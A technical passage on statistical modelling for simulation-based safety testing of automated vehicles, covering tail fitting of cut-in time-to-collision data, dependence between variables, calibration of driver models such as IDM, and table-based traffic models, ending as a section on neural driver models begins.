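The meaningful comparison is the difference in points, which measures the ratio of the two likelihoods. If the families have the same number of parameters, a difference of 10 means that the data are about 150 times as likely under one as under the other (e⁵ ≈ 148). A common rule of thumb treats anything above 10 as very strong evidence. A percentage difference has no such meaning, because the total grows with the number of events and depends on the units.

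If 1/TTC has a mean of 0.1 per second, the exponential's BIC over 173,692 events is about −452,000, and a 0.23% difference is 1,040 points. Measuring 1/TTC per minute instead changes the BIC to about 970,000, so the same 1,040 points is only 0.11%. If the 0.23% came from a single speed group with a third of the events, the difference would still be nearly 350 points. BIC also treats events as independent, but these came from only 98 cars. Even if they carried only as much information as about 17,000 independent events, the difference would be about 100 points.

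Zhao and colleagues give the size of the difference but not which distribution it favours. It almost certainly favours the Pareto. The exponential is a limiting case of the generalised Pareto, so the best Pareto fit can't have a lower likelihood, and its BIC can be at most 24 points (about 0.005%) worse, which is the penalty for its two extra parameters.

The choice of distribution can change the tail, as in the illustrative example below. Both distributions have a mean of 0.1 per second, and the Pareto has a shape of 0.1 and θ = 0.

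| | Exponential | Generalised Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 1/TTC exceeds 0.5 (TTC under 2 s) | 0.0067 | 0.0121 |
| Chance that 1/TTC exceeds 1 (TTC under 1 s) | 0.000045 | 0.00057 |
| Expected number in 173,692 cut-ins with TTC under 1 s | 8 | 99 |

The Pareto makes a TTC under two seconds 1.8 times as likely, and a TTC under one second about 12 times as likely. If a vehicle crashed if and only if the TTC was under one second, its estimated crash rate would also be about 12 times as high. The two curves would be hard to tell apart on an ordinary histogram.

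If the data came from this Pareto distribution, the BIC difference would be only about 0.41%. A difference of 0.23% corresponds to a smaller shape parameter, about 0.076, but that still makes a TTC below one second eight times as likely as it is under the exponential. This doesn't prove that Zhao and colleagues' crash rate was too low by a factor of eight, because the mean of 0.1 is invented and the Pareto's better BIC may come from fitting ordinary cut-ins better. In the example, about 99% of cut-ins have a TTC above two seconds and contribute most of the BIC, so a distribution can have a BIC that is better by a thousand points and still have the wrong tail.

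Differences between drivers are also a reason to expect a tail heavier than exponential. Suppose each driver's values of 1/TTC follow an exponential distribution, but some drivers habitually leave less room than others. Those drivers then produce most of the extreme values, and the pooled tail is heavier than that of an exponential with the same mean. If the drivers' rates (1/λ) follow a gamma distribution, the pooled values follow a generalised Pareto exactly. A shape of 0.1 requires those rates to have a standard deviation of about 32% of their mean, which seems modest.

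The standard error of the fitted parameter does not measure how much the result depends on the choice of distribution. Xu and colleagues' exponential for Shanghai has a mean of 0.0647 per second, with a standard error of 0.0004. Moving the mean by two standard errors changes the chance of a TTC under one second by about 20%. Switching to a Pareto with the same mean and a shape of 0.1 would multiply that chance by more than 200.

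### Fitting the tail separately

With 173,692 recorded cut-ins, the chance that the next one has a shorter TTC than all of them is, on average, 1 in 173,693, or 5.8 in a million. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016) used the same cut-ins in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* and estimated a crash chance of 0.74 in a million. In principle, all of those crashes could start from a TTC shorter than any in the logs. A model's behavior beyond the largest recorded value of 1/TTC may therefore determine the estimate.

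Their remedy for a fit dominated by ordinary driving is a piecewise mixture. They cut the range of values into intervals and fit a separate distribution within each:

P(x) = π₁ · f₁(x) + π₂ · f₂(x) + …

Each f is zero outside its own interval, and each π is the share of recorded events in that interval. Ordinary cut-ins therefore can't distort the tail. If 1% of the events lie in the last interval, the model gives that interval a probability of 1%, and only those events determine the shape of the curve there.

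Huang and colleagues fitted 1/gap with three exponential pieces. They fitted 1/TTC separately in each of three speed groups, using a mixture of two normal distributions for ordinary values and an exponential for the tail. The whole model has 18 parameters, compared with 4 for the single distributions. The density jumps where two pieces meet, but these jumps matter little because the crash rate depends on the area under the curve.

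Beyond the largest observation, a piecewise model still extrapolates an exponential, but fits it only to dangerous events. If the Pareto distribution in the illustrative example is the true one, the probability of a TTC below one second is 0.00057. An exponential fitted to all the data gives 0.000045, one fitted only to events with a TTC under five seconds gives 0.00019, and one fitted only to events under two seconds gives 0.00048. The piecewise model therefore removes most of the error if the analyst sets the boundary far enough into the tail.

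How to place the boundaries systematically is an open question, according to the fuller account of the method, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017). Moving a boundary outwards makes the tail more relevant to crashes but leaves fewer events to fit.

Huang and colleagues found that the piecewise and single models gave similar crash probabilities, but the piecewise model needed about a third fewer simulations. The similar probabilities would suggest that the two tails are close where crashes occur, provided each run used its own fitted model. If both runs used the same nominal model and differed only in the sampling distribution, their results had to agree. The earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues doesn't resolve this. Its figures work out to about one crash per 150,000 closing cut-ins, nine times the rate that Huang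 and colleagues found, for a vehicle with the same two driver-assistance functions. Different vehicle settings could explain the gap as easily as different distributions.

### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate avoids choosing a family at all. It places a small bump, usually a normal curve, on each recorded value and averages the bumps:

P(x) = (1 / (n · h)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

K is the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth h is its width. The estimate follows the true distribution closely where data are plentiful, but it fails in the tail because it puts almost no probability more than a few bandwidths beyond the largest recorded value.

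Suppose 173,692 values of 1/TTC follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per second. The largest would typically be about 1.26 per second, which is a TTC of 0.79 seconds. A standard rule of thumb, designed to fit the bulk of the data well, gives a bandwidth of about 0.0066. The estimate therefore gives almost no probability to any TTC under about 0.78 seconds. Just above that, the few extreme observations form spikes with almost no density between them. If a simulated crash starts from a value between two spikes, its importance weight is close to zero, even though a real driver could easily have produced that value.

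A wider bandwidth fills the gaps but exaggerates the tail. For exponential data with mean λ, normal kernels with bandwidth h multiply the tail probability by about exp(h² / 2λ²). The increase is negligible at a bandwidth of 0.0066 but reaches 65% at 0.1. Such a wide bandwidth would also put substantial probability on negative values of 1/TTC, which would mean the gap was opening. Kernel estimates are therefore best used for the ordinary range, with the tail fitted separately.

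### Dependence between gap and TTC

The independence assumption can fail even if each variable's distribution is right. Xu and colleagues selected cut-ins in which both vehicles travelled at less than 40 m/s, but modelled speed, gap and TTC as independent. Suppose a car cuts in at 30 m/s ahead of the vehicle under test, with a TTC of 2 seconds. The closing speed must be under 10 m/s to keep the vehicle under test below 40 m/s, so the gap must be under 20 metres. Only 18% of gaps in their fitted distribution are that short. With the other 82%, the vehicle under test would be travelling faster than any vehicle in the selected data. Truncating each variable separately does not prevent this, because the limit applies to a combination of the three.

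These impossible combinations are also the most dangerous ones. If R is the gap and T the TTC, the closing speed is R/T, and the constant deceleration needed to avoid a crash, starting immediately, is

(R / T)² / (2R) = R / (2T²)

At a TTC of 2 seconds, a 10-metre gap requires braking at 1.25 m/s², while a 60-metre gap requires 7.5 m/s², because the vehicle is then closing at 30 m/s. A model that pairs short TTCs with long gaps too often will therefore overstate the crash rate. If this happens because the model treats TTC and gap as independent, the error may partly offset the error from an exponential tail that is too light.

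Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017), in *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic*, acknowledge that the independence assumption came from looking at the data and was "not strictly proved". They replaced it with a joint model of speed, 1/TTC and 1/gap, using a mixture of three-dimensional normal distributions. Each component has its own centre, spread and correlations, so the mixture can represent short TTCs that occur mostly with short gaps. They truncated the mixture to keep the gap positive and chose nine components, where BIC reached a local minimum, for a total of 89 parameters.

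Beyond the largest observation, the component with the widest spread in that direction determines the tail, which is therefore normal. Between three and six standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution, the probability of a larger value drops by a factor of about 1.4 million, compared with a factor of 20 over three standard deviations in the tail of an exponential distribution. A joint model can therefore describe dependence well in ordinary cut-ins but give too little probability to the worst ones. Choosing the number of components by BIC doesn't prevent this, because most of the score comes from ordinary cut-ins.

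The joint model gave a crash probability of about 1.15 in a million, 55% above the piecewise result. Huang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.97 in a million after a million tests. That interval is centred on 1.5, so it doesn't match the estimate. The joint model changed both the dependence between variables and the shape of the tails, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

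### The Shanghai correction

Most studies compare accelerated results with a plain simulation that uses the same fitted distributions. Xu and colleagues also compared their conflict rate with one calculated from the recorded cut-ins. Conflicts are far more common than crashes, and occur when the vehicle under test enters a zone reaching from 1.2 metres ahead of the cutting-in car's front bumper to 9 metres behind its rear bumper. The accelerated and plain simulations agreed with each other, but both differed from the rate in the recorded data.

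To remove the difference, Xu and colleagues subtract a correction:

corrected rate = estimated rate − a · (fitted mean of 1/gap − recorded mean of 1/gap) − b · (fitted mean of 1/TTC − recorded mean of 1/TTC)

They choose a and b using part of the recorded data, and report that the correction makes the result 23% more accurate. The comparison is valuable because it revealed an error that the simulations could not. It also suggests that the fitted distributions gave a noticeably wrong rate even for an event that happened in about one in 250 cut-ins.

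The correction is much less useful for crashes, because means contain almost no information about the tail. The exponential and Pareto distributions in the illustrative example have the same mean, so the correction would treat them as equally accurate, although a TTC under one second is 12 times as likely under one as under the other. The problem is worse for an exponential fitted by maximum likelihood. Its mean always equals the mean of the data, so the TTC term is zero except for chance differences between parts of the data.

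Crashes are also too rare for the model to be calibrated to a recorded crash rate. At 0.74 crashes per million cut-ins, 32,104 cut-ins would contain about 0.02 crashes. There is also no reason to expect the same a and b to apply to both conflicts and crashes, or to different vehicles, since each vehicle responds differently to a change in gap or TTC. The correction does not change the model's Pareto and exponential tails beyond the largest observation.

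### A fitting procedure and its checks

Fitting the tail of an encounter model separately, with standard extreme-value methods, is safer. The numbers below continue the illustrative example.

1. Set aside some of the recording cars before fitting anything. Splitting the data by car is better than splitting by event, because cut-ins recorded by the same car tend to occur on the same roads.

2. Inspect the most extreme events individually. A tracking error can create a TTC of half a second, and a few false ones can change the fitted shape. Remove an event only if the recording shows that it is wrong, and not because it looks unusual. Automatic methods that play down outliers are unsuitable for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues used one in their car-following model, where it reduces the influence of unusual accelerations on the fit.

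3. Find where the tail begins. For a range of limits u, calculate by how much 1/TTC exceeds u on average, among the events that exceed it. For an exponential distribution, the answer is the same at every limit. For the Pareto in the example it rises from 0.100 at u = 0 to 0.122 at u = 0.2 and 0.156 at u = 0.5. A line that keeps rising rules out an exponential tail. The tail can begin where the line becomes straight.

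4. Fit a generalised Pareto to the events beyond that limit, and keep the uncertainty in the shape. With N events in the tail, the standard error of k is about (1 + k)/√N. The 2,094 events that the example Pareto puts under two seconds would give a standard error of 0.024, enough to distinguish a shape of 0.1 from zero. In the Shanghai data, the fitted exponential implies only about 14 cut-ins with a TTC under two seconds, which would leave a standard error of nearly 0.3. An analyst with so few events has to start the tail at a longer TTC or accept that the shape is largely unknown.

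5. Count the extreme events and compare the counts with the model's predictions, first in the data used for fitting and then in the data set aside. The exponential in the example predicts 8 cut-ins under one second among 173,692, with a 95% range of 3 to 14. If the logs contain 99, the exponential is wrong, whatever its BIC. This check takes minutes and is more revealing than any overall measure of fit.

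6. Check a quantity that the model calculates but nobody fitted. In the cut-in model, this is the speed of the following vehicle. Generate a large number of cut-ins, keep those with a TTC under three seconds and compare the following speeds with the recorded ones. Too many very high speeds would show that independence fails among the dangerous events, even if it looks reasonable overall.

7. Run the vehicle under test from the recorded starting conditions and count a mild event such as a conflict. Then do the same with cut-ins generated by the model. A difference shows that the fit is wrong somewhere, although agreement on conflicts doesn't guarantee agreement on crashes.

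8. Calculate the crash rate with every tail that survives these checks, and report the range. Huang and colleagues (2019) show how to do this cheaply for different parameter values. They repeatedly resample the data, refit the distribution and reweight the stored tests, so that no new simulations are needed. The same reweighting works for a different family if the stored tests reach far enough into the tail.

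Tests drawn from an exponential sampling distribution do not meet that condition if the tail is Pareto. The Pareto density eventually falls more slowly than the exponential, whatever the exponential's mean, so the importance weights grow without limit. If crashes occur at all sufficiently short TTCs, the variance of the estimate is infinite. A run that misses the most extreme values can still produce a narrow confidence interval. The remedy is to draw new tests from a distribution whose tail is at least as heavy as the heaviest one under consideration.

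## Building driver models that choose an action at every step

The encounter models in the previous section cover a few seconds of driving and assume the other car holds its speed. A longer test also involves cars behind and alongside, which respond to the vehicle under test. Yan and colleagues note that many companies have simulated traffic by replaying recordings, but replayed traffic can't react. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) points out that this traffic stops being realistic once the vehicle under test departs from the recording.

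Suppose the recording car drove at 30 m/s with another car 30 metres behind it. If the vehicle under test replaces the recording car and drives at 27 m/s, the replayed car behind hits it after ten seconds. A real driver would have slowed down, so this crash should not count against the vehicle under test. Replay can also miss crashes. A driver who saw a larger gap might have cut in, but the replayed car stays in its lane.

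In a step-by-step model, the background vehicles react. To fit one, analysts need a probability for every action in every situation, including situations that drivers in the logs rarely or never met.

### The probability of an episode

An episode is one simulated test from start to finish. As before, s stands for the state of the traffic and u for the background vehicles' actions. The software under test supplies its own actions as the simulation runs, so P has to cover only the background vehicles:

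P(x) = P(s₀) · P(u₀ | s₀) · P(u₁ | s₀, u₀, s₁) · P(u₂ | s₀, u₀, s₁, u₁, s₂) · …

Each factor here depends on everything that has happened so far. Nobody can estimate such factors from logs, because hardly any history occurs twice. Feng and colleagues therefore make the Markov assumption: once the current state is known, earlier events make no difference to what drivers do next. P(x) then reduces to the product given earlier, the probability of the starting state times P(u | s) for each step. Each of these factors still covers all the drivers at once. With 60 background vehicles and 33 possible actions each, there are about 10⁹¹ combinations of actions at every step. Feng and colleagues also assume that drivers choose simultaneously and independently, given the current state:

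P(u | s) = P(u¹ | s) · P(u² | s) · … · P(u⁶⁰ | s)

where u¹ is the action of vehicle 1, and so on. Finally, they let each driver's choice depend only on nearby vehicles. A driver who is following another car responds to that car alone, whereas a real driver may see brake lights three cars ahead and slow down early.

A 400-metre test at 30 m/s lasts about 13 seconds. With one decision per second, P(x) is the product of nearly 800 action probabilities, and their errors multiply.

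The independence assumption can make the estimated crash rate too high or too low. Suppose two drivers on either side of an empty lane each have a 1% chance of moving into it in a given second. Under the model, the chance that both do so at once is one in 10,000. On the road, one of them would often notice the other drifting over and give way, so the model makes this conflict too common. But if something falls off a lorry, several drivers brake hard together, and the model makes this too rare. If each driver has a one in 1,000 chance of braking hard in a given second, the modelled chance that two particular drivers do so in the same second is only one in a million.

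### What drivers carry over from one second to the next

The Markov assumption is hard to reconcile with recorded driving. In *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an experiment in which 11 people followed an automated car through the same programme of speeds up to 12 times each. The researchers subtracted the acceleration predicted by a standard driving formula from each driver's actual acceleration. The remainder had a correlation of 0.569 with its own value five seconds later, compared with 0.219 for simulated drivers with independent random noise.

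*Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhang and Sun, 2022) found similar persistence in highD, the German drone dataset, and concluded that taking the previous five seconds into account improves the model. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) reports that ignoring persistence also biases the fitted parameters.

The length of the time step therefore affects how traffic behaves, even with the same distribution of accelerations. Feng and colleagues' drivers choose once a second. Those in Yang, Sun and colleagues' *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) choose every 0.1 seconds. Suppose a driver's accelerations have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² around zero, and the driver doesn't correct for the resulting changes in speed. After ten seconds, the change in speed has a standard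 deviation of

- 0.5 m/s if the driver draws a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds
- 1.6 m/s if the driver draws one every second
- 3.5 m/s if the driver holds each one for five seconds

When the model draws a new action at every short step, the randomness averages out. A simulated driver who draws hard braking for one 0.1-second step will probably draw something milder at the next, so sustained hard braking almost never happens unless the state makes it likely. The model still reproduces a driver who keeps braking because the car ahead is braking, since the state includes the closing speed, but not one who keeps braking for a reason outside the state, such as a missed exit or a phone call.

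### The Intelligent Driver Model

The standard formula that Zhou and colleagues subtracted is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). It calculates a driver's acceleration from their speed v, the gap d to the car ahead and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = A · [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (d* / d)²]

d* = d₀ + v · T + v · Δv / (2 · √(A · B))

The first part makes the driver speed up toward the desired speed v₀. The last term in the brackets slows the driver down when the gap is shorter than the desired gap d*. A is the maximum acceleration, B a comfortable deceleration, T the desired time between the two cars, d₀ the gap at a standstill, and δ a constant that controls how acceleration decreases near the desired speed.

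Yan and colleagues calibrated the IDM formula to Michigan driving and obtained A = 0.8 m/s², B = 1.3 m/s², v₀ = 37 m/s, T = 0.8 s, d₀ = 0.1 m and δ = 3. With these values, a driver travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres behind a car at the same speed, slows down at 0.14 m/s². If the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the formula gives braking of 8.1 m/s², although constant braking of 0.42 m/s² would be enough to avoid a crash. The IDM responds to every danger immediately and with a large margin, which is useful for studying traffic jams but produces almost no crashes to count.

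The formula also always gives the same acceleration in the same state. Modellers often add normally distributed noise, and Yan and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² in their random version of the IDM. With that noise, a simulated driver brakes at least 1.5 m/s² harder than the formula once in 3.5 million draws. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that noise with such a light tail leads to simulated crash rates well below the real ones.

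Calibration can remove even this noise. A common method simulates many runs, measures how far each one is from the recorded trajectory, and chooses the parameters with the smallest average error. Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected squared error is

(difference between the means)² + variance of the simulated runs + variance of the real runs

Making the simulated driver less random always lowers the middle term, so this method is biased towards zero randomness. In a test on simulated data with a true noise level of 0.47, it estimated the noise level as zero. Maximum likelihood applied to each step estimated 0.468, although it had the advantage of being given all the other parameters.

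Maximum likelihood requires a formula for the probability of each step. When a simulator has no such formula, Zhou and colleagues recommend the energy score, which is the average distance between simulated and real runs minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated runs. The subtracted term rewards spread, so an overconfident model no longer gets the best score. On the 11 drivers, a band meant to contain 90% of new observations contained 0.1% with the common method and 42% with the energy score. The energy score did much better, but the model's formula was still too rigid to describe these drivers.

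### Tables of recorded behaviour

Yan and colleagues avoid formulas wherever they have data. They sort the recordings by situation and count how often drivers took each action. This produces six behaviour models:

- free driving, where acceleration depends only on the driver's own speed
- car following, where it depends on speed, gap and closing speed
- cutting in ahead of a vehicle in the next lane
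- changing lanes with no adjacent vehicle, with one, and with two (three separate models)

Counting requires dividing continuous driving into cells. The two acceleration models use speed steps of 0.2 m/s. Other speeds use steps of 1 m/s, and distances use steps of 1 metre. The 33 possible actions are the same as in Feng and colleagues' model, and the 31 accelerations among them are spaced 0.2 m/s² apart.

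At each decision, the simulation looks up the probabilities of a left lane change, a right lane change, and each of the 31 accelerations. It then scales them to sum to one and draws an action. If the tables give 0.01 for left, 0.005 for right, and a total of 1 for the accelerations, the sum before scaling is 1.015, and the driver stays in the lane 98.5% of the time.

The car-following table has about 240,000 states if closing speeds range from −10 to 10 m/s and gaps go up to 115 metres. At ten readings per second, the 8,200 hours of driving contain nearly 300 million readings, which is plenty on average. But most readings fall in a few ordinary states, and consecutive readings are nearly identical.

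Lane changes are much scarcer. A cut-in depends on three speeds and two distances, which makes over 120 million possible cells. Feng and colleagues found only 14,000 lane changes of all kinds in the same two Michigan datasets, or at most one for every 8,700 cells.

The moving average fills in some of the zeros. Suppose the recorded probabilities of three neighbouring accelerations are 0, 0.003 and 0.012. Averaging over three entries changes the middle one to 0.005 and raises the first to at least 0.001, although no recorded driver in that state chose it. For states with no data at all, Yan and colleagues use the IDM for acceleration and the MOBIL rule for lane changes. Under MOBIL, a driver changes lanes if this improves their own acceleration by enough to outweigh part of the acceleration other drivers lose, and if the driver behind won't have to brake too hard. Neural driver models, the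 subject of the next section, instead fill the gaps by generalising from similar states.

The team's simulated drivers changed lanes once every 4.86 km, close to the 4.45 km reported in a 2004 study of American highways, even though the team did not fit lane-change frequency directly. This comparison checks how often the simulated drivers change lanes, but not whether they move into dangerously small gaps.

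### Choices in the appendices

Several choices that affect the crash rate appear only in the appendices of Yan and colleagues' paper. The likely effects in the last column are inferences, because the team did not vary these choices one at a time.

| Choice | Consequence in the simulation | Likely effect on the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerations stay between −4 and 2 m/s² | Cars ahead never brake very hard, but cars behind can't either | Unclear |
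| Smoothing leaves out states that lead to an inevitable crash | No probability spreads into the most dangerous states | Lower |
| Every lane change takes one second | The vehicle under test gets little warning | Higher |
| All drivers use the same tables | No driver is consistently aggressive | Probably lower |
| IDM and MOBIL take over where data are missing | Drivers become careful in the rarest situations | Lower |

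The acceleration limit can affect which states count as inevitable crashes. A driver closing at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to avoid a collision when braking at 4 m/s², but only 6.25 metres at 8 m/s². If the analysts apply a model's limit of 4 m/s², a gap of 10 metres counts as an inevitable crash, even though a real driver braking at 8 m/s² could stop in time. Smoothing then leaves out a situation that people survive and that an autonomous vehicle should be able to handle.

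The one-second lane change has the opposite effect. If a real lane change takes four seconds, a vehicle that notices the first sideways movement has three more seconds to respond than it has in the model. Braking at 2 m/s² for those three seconds would slow it by 6 m/s, enough to cancel most closing speeds. Yang and colleagues' simulated drivers cut in even faster, within a single 0.1-second step.

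Treating all drivers as identical may be the most consequential simplification, and Yan and colleagues list it among their limitations. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, stable differences between drivers accounted for 75% of the variation that the formula left unexplained, and variation within individual drivers accounted for the rest.

Pooling all drivers into one table of action probabilities can make crashes look far too rare. Suppose one driver in 100 is reckless and takes a risky action with probability 0.5 every second, while the others never do. The pooled table gives every driver a probability of 0.005. If a crash requires three risky actions in a row, the true chance that a random driver takes them in a given three seconds is 0.01 × 0.5³, or about one in 800. The pooled table gives 0.005³, or one in eight million. It underestimates the chance of this sequence by a factor of 10,000,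 even though its probability for a single action is correct on average.

Zhang and Sun's hierarchical model can represent such differences. Each driver has their own IDM parameters, which come from a distribution shared by the whole population. A simulation can draw them once for each driver and keep them for the entire test. The approach is harder to apply to tables, because few drivers contribute enough data to fill a table of their own.

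### How small errors accumulate

A step-by-step model can be nearly right at each step and wrong after several minutes. Suppose drivers have only two speeds, slow and fast, and switch from either to the other with a probability of 0.010 per second. In the long run they spend half their time at each speed. If the fitted table instead gives 0.012 for speeding up and 0.008 for slowing down, the long-run share of fast driving is

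0.012 / (0.012 + 0.008) = 60%

The errors of 0.002 would be almost invisible in a comparison of single steps, but they move the speed distribution by ten percentage points.

Yan and colleagues ran their tables on a simulated three-lane highway with about 60 vehicles. Each of 100 simulations had a ten-minute warm-up followed by five minutes of measurement. They compared the resulting speeds and gaps with the recorded ones using the Hellinger distance:

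H = √(1 − Σ √(p · q))

where p and q are the two probabilities of the same value. H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. For speed it was 0.786, so the simulated traffic had drifted far from the driving on which the tables were based. Feng and colleagues had reported a close match for tables built in much the same way, and the two papers don't explain the difference.

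To repair the drift, Yan and colleagues look for the smallest change to the tables that makes the long-run speeds correct. Write F for the table of action probabilities, T(F) for the resulting probabilities of moving from one speed to another, and π for the recorded speed distribution. For free driving, the problem is

minimise the distance between F and the original table, subject to π · T(F) = π

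Under this condition, traffic that starts with the recorded distribution of speeds still has that distribution after the next step. The probabilities in each state must also sum to one, and none may be negative. Because π is fixed, all these conditions are linear in F. Yan and colleagues call the problem a linear program, although their distance measure, the square root of the summed squared changes, makes the objective quadratic. Standard software can solve either kind of problem quickly.

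Car following is more complicated because the next gap also depends on the car ahead. The team assumes that the car ahead has settled into its long-run behaviour, then applies the same condition to speed, gap and closing speed together. It leaves the four lane-changing tables unchanged.

The results below include two versions of SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. One uses the IDM and the other uses Wiedemann 99, another car-following formula. Both formulas were calibrated to the Michigan data.

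| Traffic model | Hellinger distance, speed | Hellinger distance, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tables before correction | 0.786 | 0.237 |
| Tables after correction | 0.147 | 0.197 |
| SUMO with IDM | 0.755 | 0.659 |
| SUMO with Wiedemann 99 | 0.629 | 0.691 |

Before the correction, the tables had much smaller gap errors than the formulas but slightly larger speed errors. The correction removed most of the tables' speed error and a little of their gap error.

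However, a model can have the right long-run distribution and still behave wrongly. In the two-speed example, any two equal switching probabilities produce a 50–50 split. The correction changes 0.012 and 0.008 to 0.010 each, which happens to be the true value. If the true values were both 0.015, the correction would still give 0.010, and the simulated drivers would change speed too rarely.

The correction could also distort rare actions. Raising a probability from 0.3 to 0.301 counts as the same amount of change as raising one from 0.00001 to 0.00101, although the second makes the action 101 times as common. Extreme actions are also the most efficient to adjust, because they change the speed most.

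In a simplified case with a single state, drivers almost always keep their acceleration within 0.6 m/s² of zero, and the correction has to lower the average acceleration by 0.02 m/s², a tenth of one grid step. The smallest adjustment by this measure adds about 0.001 to the probability of braking at 4 m/s². If that probability is one in 100,000 in the logs, such braking becomes roughly 100 times as common. The actual correction has to satisfy many conditions at once, so the effect could be much smaller, but nothing in the objective prevents large relative changes to the rare entries on which the crash rate depends. Comparing the frequency of hard braking before and after the correction would show whether this has happened.

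### No crashes or 276

Yan and colleagues then tested the same vehicle, controlled by a combination of the IDM and MOBIL, in two kinds of traffic. Over five million 400-metre runs in each, it had no crashes among SUMO's calibrated IDM traffic and 276 among vehicles driven by the corrected tables.

Five million runs of 400 metres are two million kilometres, or 1.24 million miles. The result for the table-based traffic is therefore

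276 / 1,240,000 ≈ 2.2 crashes per 10,000 miles

or one crash every 4,500 miles. Feng and colleagues put the average for human drivers on US highways at one per 479,000 miles, so the simulated vehicle crashed about 106 times as often. The Michigan rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles that Liu and colleagues use gives a ratio of 74. Some of this difference may come from the definition of a crash, since a simulation counts every contact and official statistics miss many minor ones.

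The absence of crashes in 1.24 million miles of IDM traffic can't by itself prove that this traffic is too safe. At the human highway rate, that distance would contain 2.6 crashes on average, with a 7% chance of none. The 95% upper limit for the IDM traffic is about 2.4 crashes per million miles, slightly above the human rate. Yan and colleagues attribute the zero to SUMO's accident-free design, which is plausible. Changing the traffic model still changed the same vehicle's crash rate by a factor of at least 90 or so.

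The excess over human drivers is harder to interpret. A crash depends on both the background traffic and the response of the vehicle under test, and this experiment varied only the traffic. The vehicle may respond poorly because its formulas don't predict sudden lane changes, or the traffic may be too dangerous because lane changes take only one second and cars may brake hard too often. Either problem, or both together, could account for a factor of 100.

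Feng and colleagues' results give good reason to suspect that the traffic contributed to the crash rate in Yan and colleagues' test. Feng and colleagues' first vehicle also combined the IDM and MOBIL, and it drove in traffic generated from tables based on the same two Michigan datasets, but it averaged 513,000 miles between crashes, 114 times as far as in Yan and colleagues' test. Yan and colleagues cite the earlier paper for their vehicle model. If the two vehicles used the same settings, almost all of the difference must come from the traffic, possibly from the correction to the tables. Otherwise, the vehicle could be responsible.

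Testers could tell whether the vehicle under test or the simulated traffic was at fault by measuring how often the modelled human drivers crash in the same traffic. A rate of about one crash every 479,000 miles would mean the vehicle was at fault, while one every few thousand miles would mean the traffic was. Liu and colleagues made this check in their Mcity simulation.

### Where each test begins

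The remaining factor in the episode formula is P(s₀), the probability of the starting state. Yan and colleagues fill each lane from back to front:

1. Place the rearmost vehicle at random within the first 50 metres, and draw its speed from the recorded speeds.
2. With a probability of 0.68, put the next vehicle within following distance. Draw the gap and relative speed from recordings of drivers travelling at the speed of the vehicle behind.
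3. Otherwise, put the next vehicle 115 to 165 metres further on, and draw its speed independently.
4. Continue until the lane is full, and redraw any arrangement that begins with a collision.

This procedure reproduces the gaps between vehicles in the same lane, but not how vehicles in neighbouring lanes are positioned relative to each other. For instance, many drivers avoid staying alongside another car, but the procedure fills each lane independently. It may therefore put too many vehicles in each other's blind spots, where a lane change is most dangerous.

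The starting state matters more in a short test than in a long one. In 13 seconds, a small error in the tables has little time to change the speed distribution, and a crash often depends on how close the vehicles were at the start. After a ten-minute warm-up, the speeds and gaps depend mostly on the tables and little on the starting state. A match between recorded and simulated traffic after 15 minutes is therefore weak evidence that 13-second tests are accurate.

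Yang and colleagues took part of the starting state from logs and chose the rest themselves. In their overtaking test, the vehicle under test drives in the right lane and approaches a slower background vehicle in the left lane, which is following another car and may cut in. The background vehicle's speed, its gap to the car ahead and its speed relative to that car come from the Michigan data. They drew the distance between the background vehicle and the vehicle under test uniformly from 20 to 100 metres, and the closing speed between the two uniformly from 5 to 10 m/s.

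Every test therefore begins with the vehicle under test catching up, at a time to collision between 2 and 20 seconds. A quarter of the tests start with a gap of 20 to 40 metres. If only 10% of real overtaking manoeuvres started that close, and all the crashes came from those starts, the estimated crash rate would be 2.5 times too high. Analysts could correct this by weighting each stored test by the probability of its starting conditions in the recorded data, divided by their probability under the uniform distribution. The corrected estimate would still miss crashes that begin with a gap under 20 metres, because the uniform distribution never produces a gap that small.

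None of this affects Yang and colleagues' main purpose of comparing the efficiency of several estimation methods on the same problem. Plain simulation needed 121 million tests to bring the half-width of the 90% confidence interval down to 30% of the estimated crash rate, which implies about one crash in four million tests. To convert that into crashes per mile, they would need to know how often such starting states occur per mile of driving, which a uniform distribution can't supply.

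## Learning driver models with neural networks

Tables of recorded behaviour use a standard formula for many rare situations. A neural network instead calculates its predictions from the whole situation, so driving recorded in common situations also affects its predictions in rare ones. This makes networks practical for busy junctions, where a table would need far too many cells. But when the logs barely cover a situation, the network's prediction is still an extrapolation, and its output doesn't indicate this.

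### What the network predicts

A driver network outputs a probability distribution over what a driver does next. Some networks give the mean and spread of a normal distribution for the next acceleration or position. Others give a probability for each entry in a fixed list of short movements. A third group generates whole trajectories several seconds long.

Engineers usually train the first two kinds by maximum likelihood, adjusting the network to minimize the average of −ln P(u | s) over all recorded actions. Rare actions hardly affect this average. Suppose drivers in some state brake hard once in 1,000 decisions, and the network gives hard braking a probability of one in 10,000. This tenfold error raises the average loss by only 0.0014, which is easily lost in the variation between training runs.

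A Gaussian can also be wrong about common actions. Suppose half the drivers waiting at a roundabout stay stopped and the other half pull out at 6 m/s. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 3 m/s and a standard deviation of 3 m/s, so simulated drivers are most likely to enter the roundabout at about 3 m/s, which no driver in the logs did.

### NeuralNDE at the Ann Arbor roundabout

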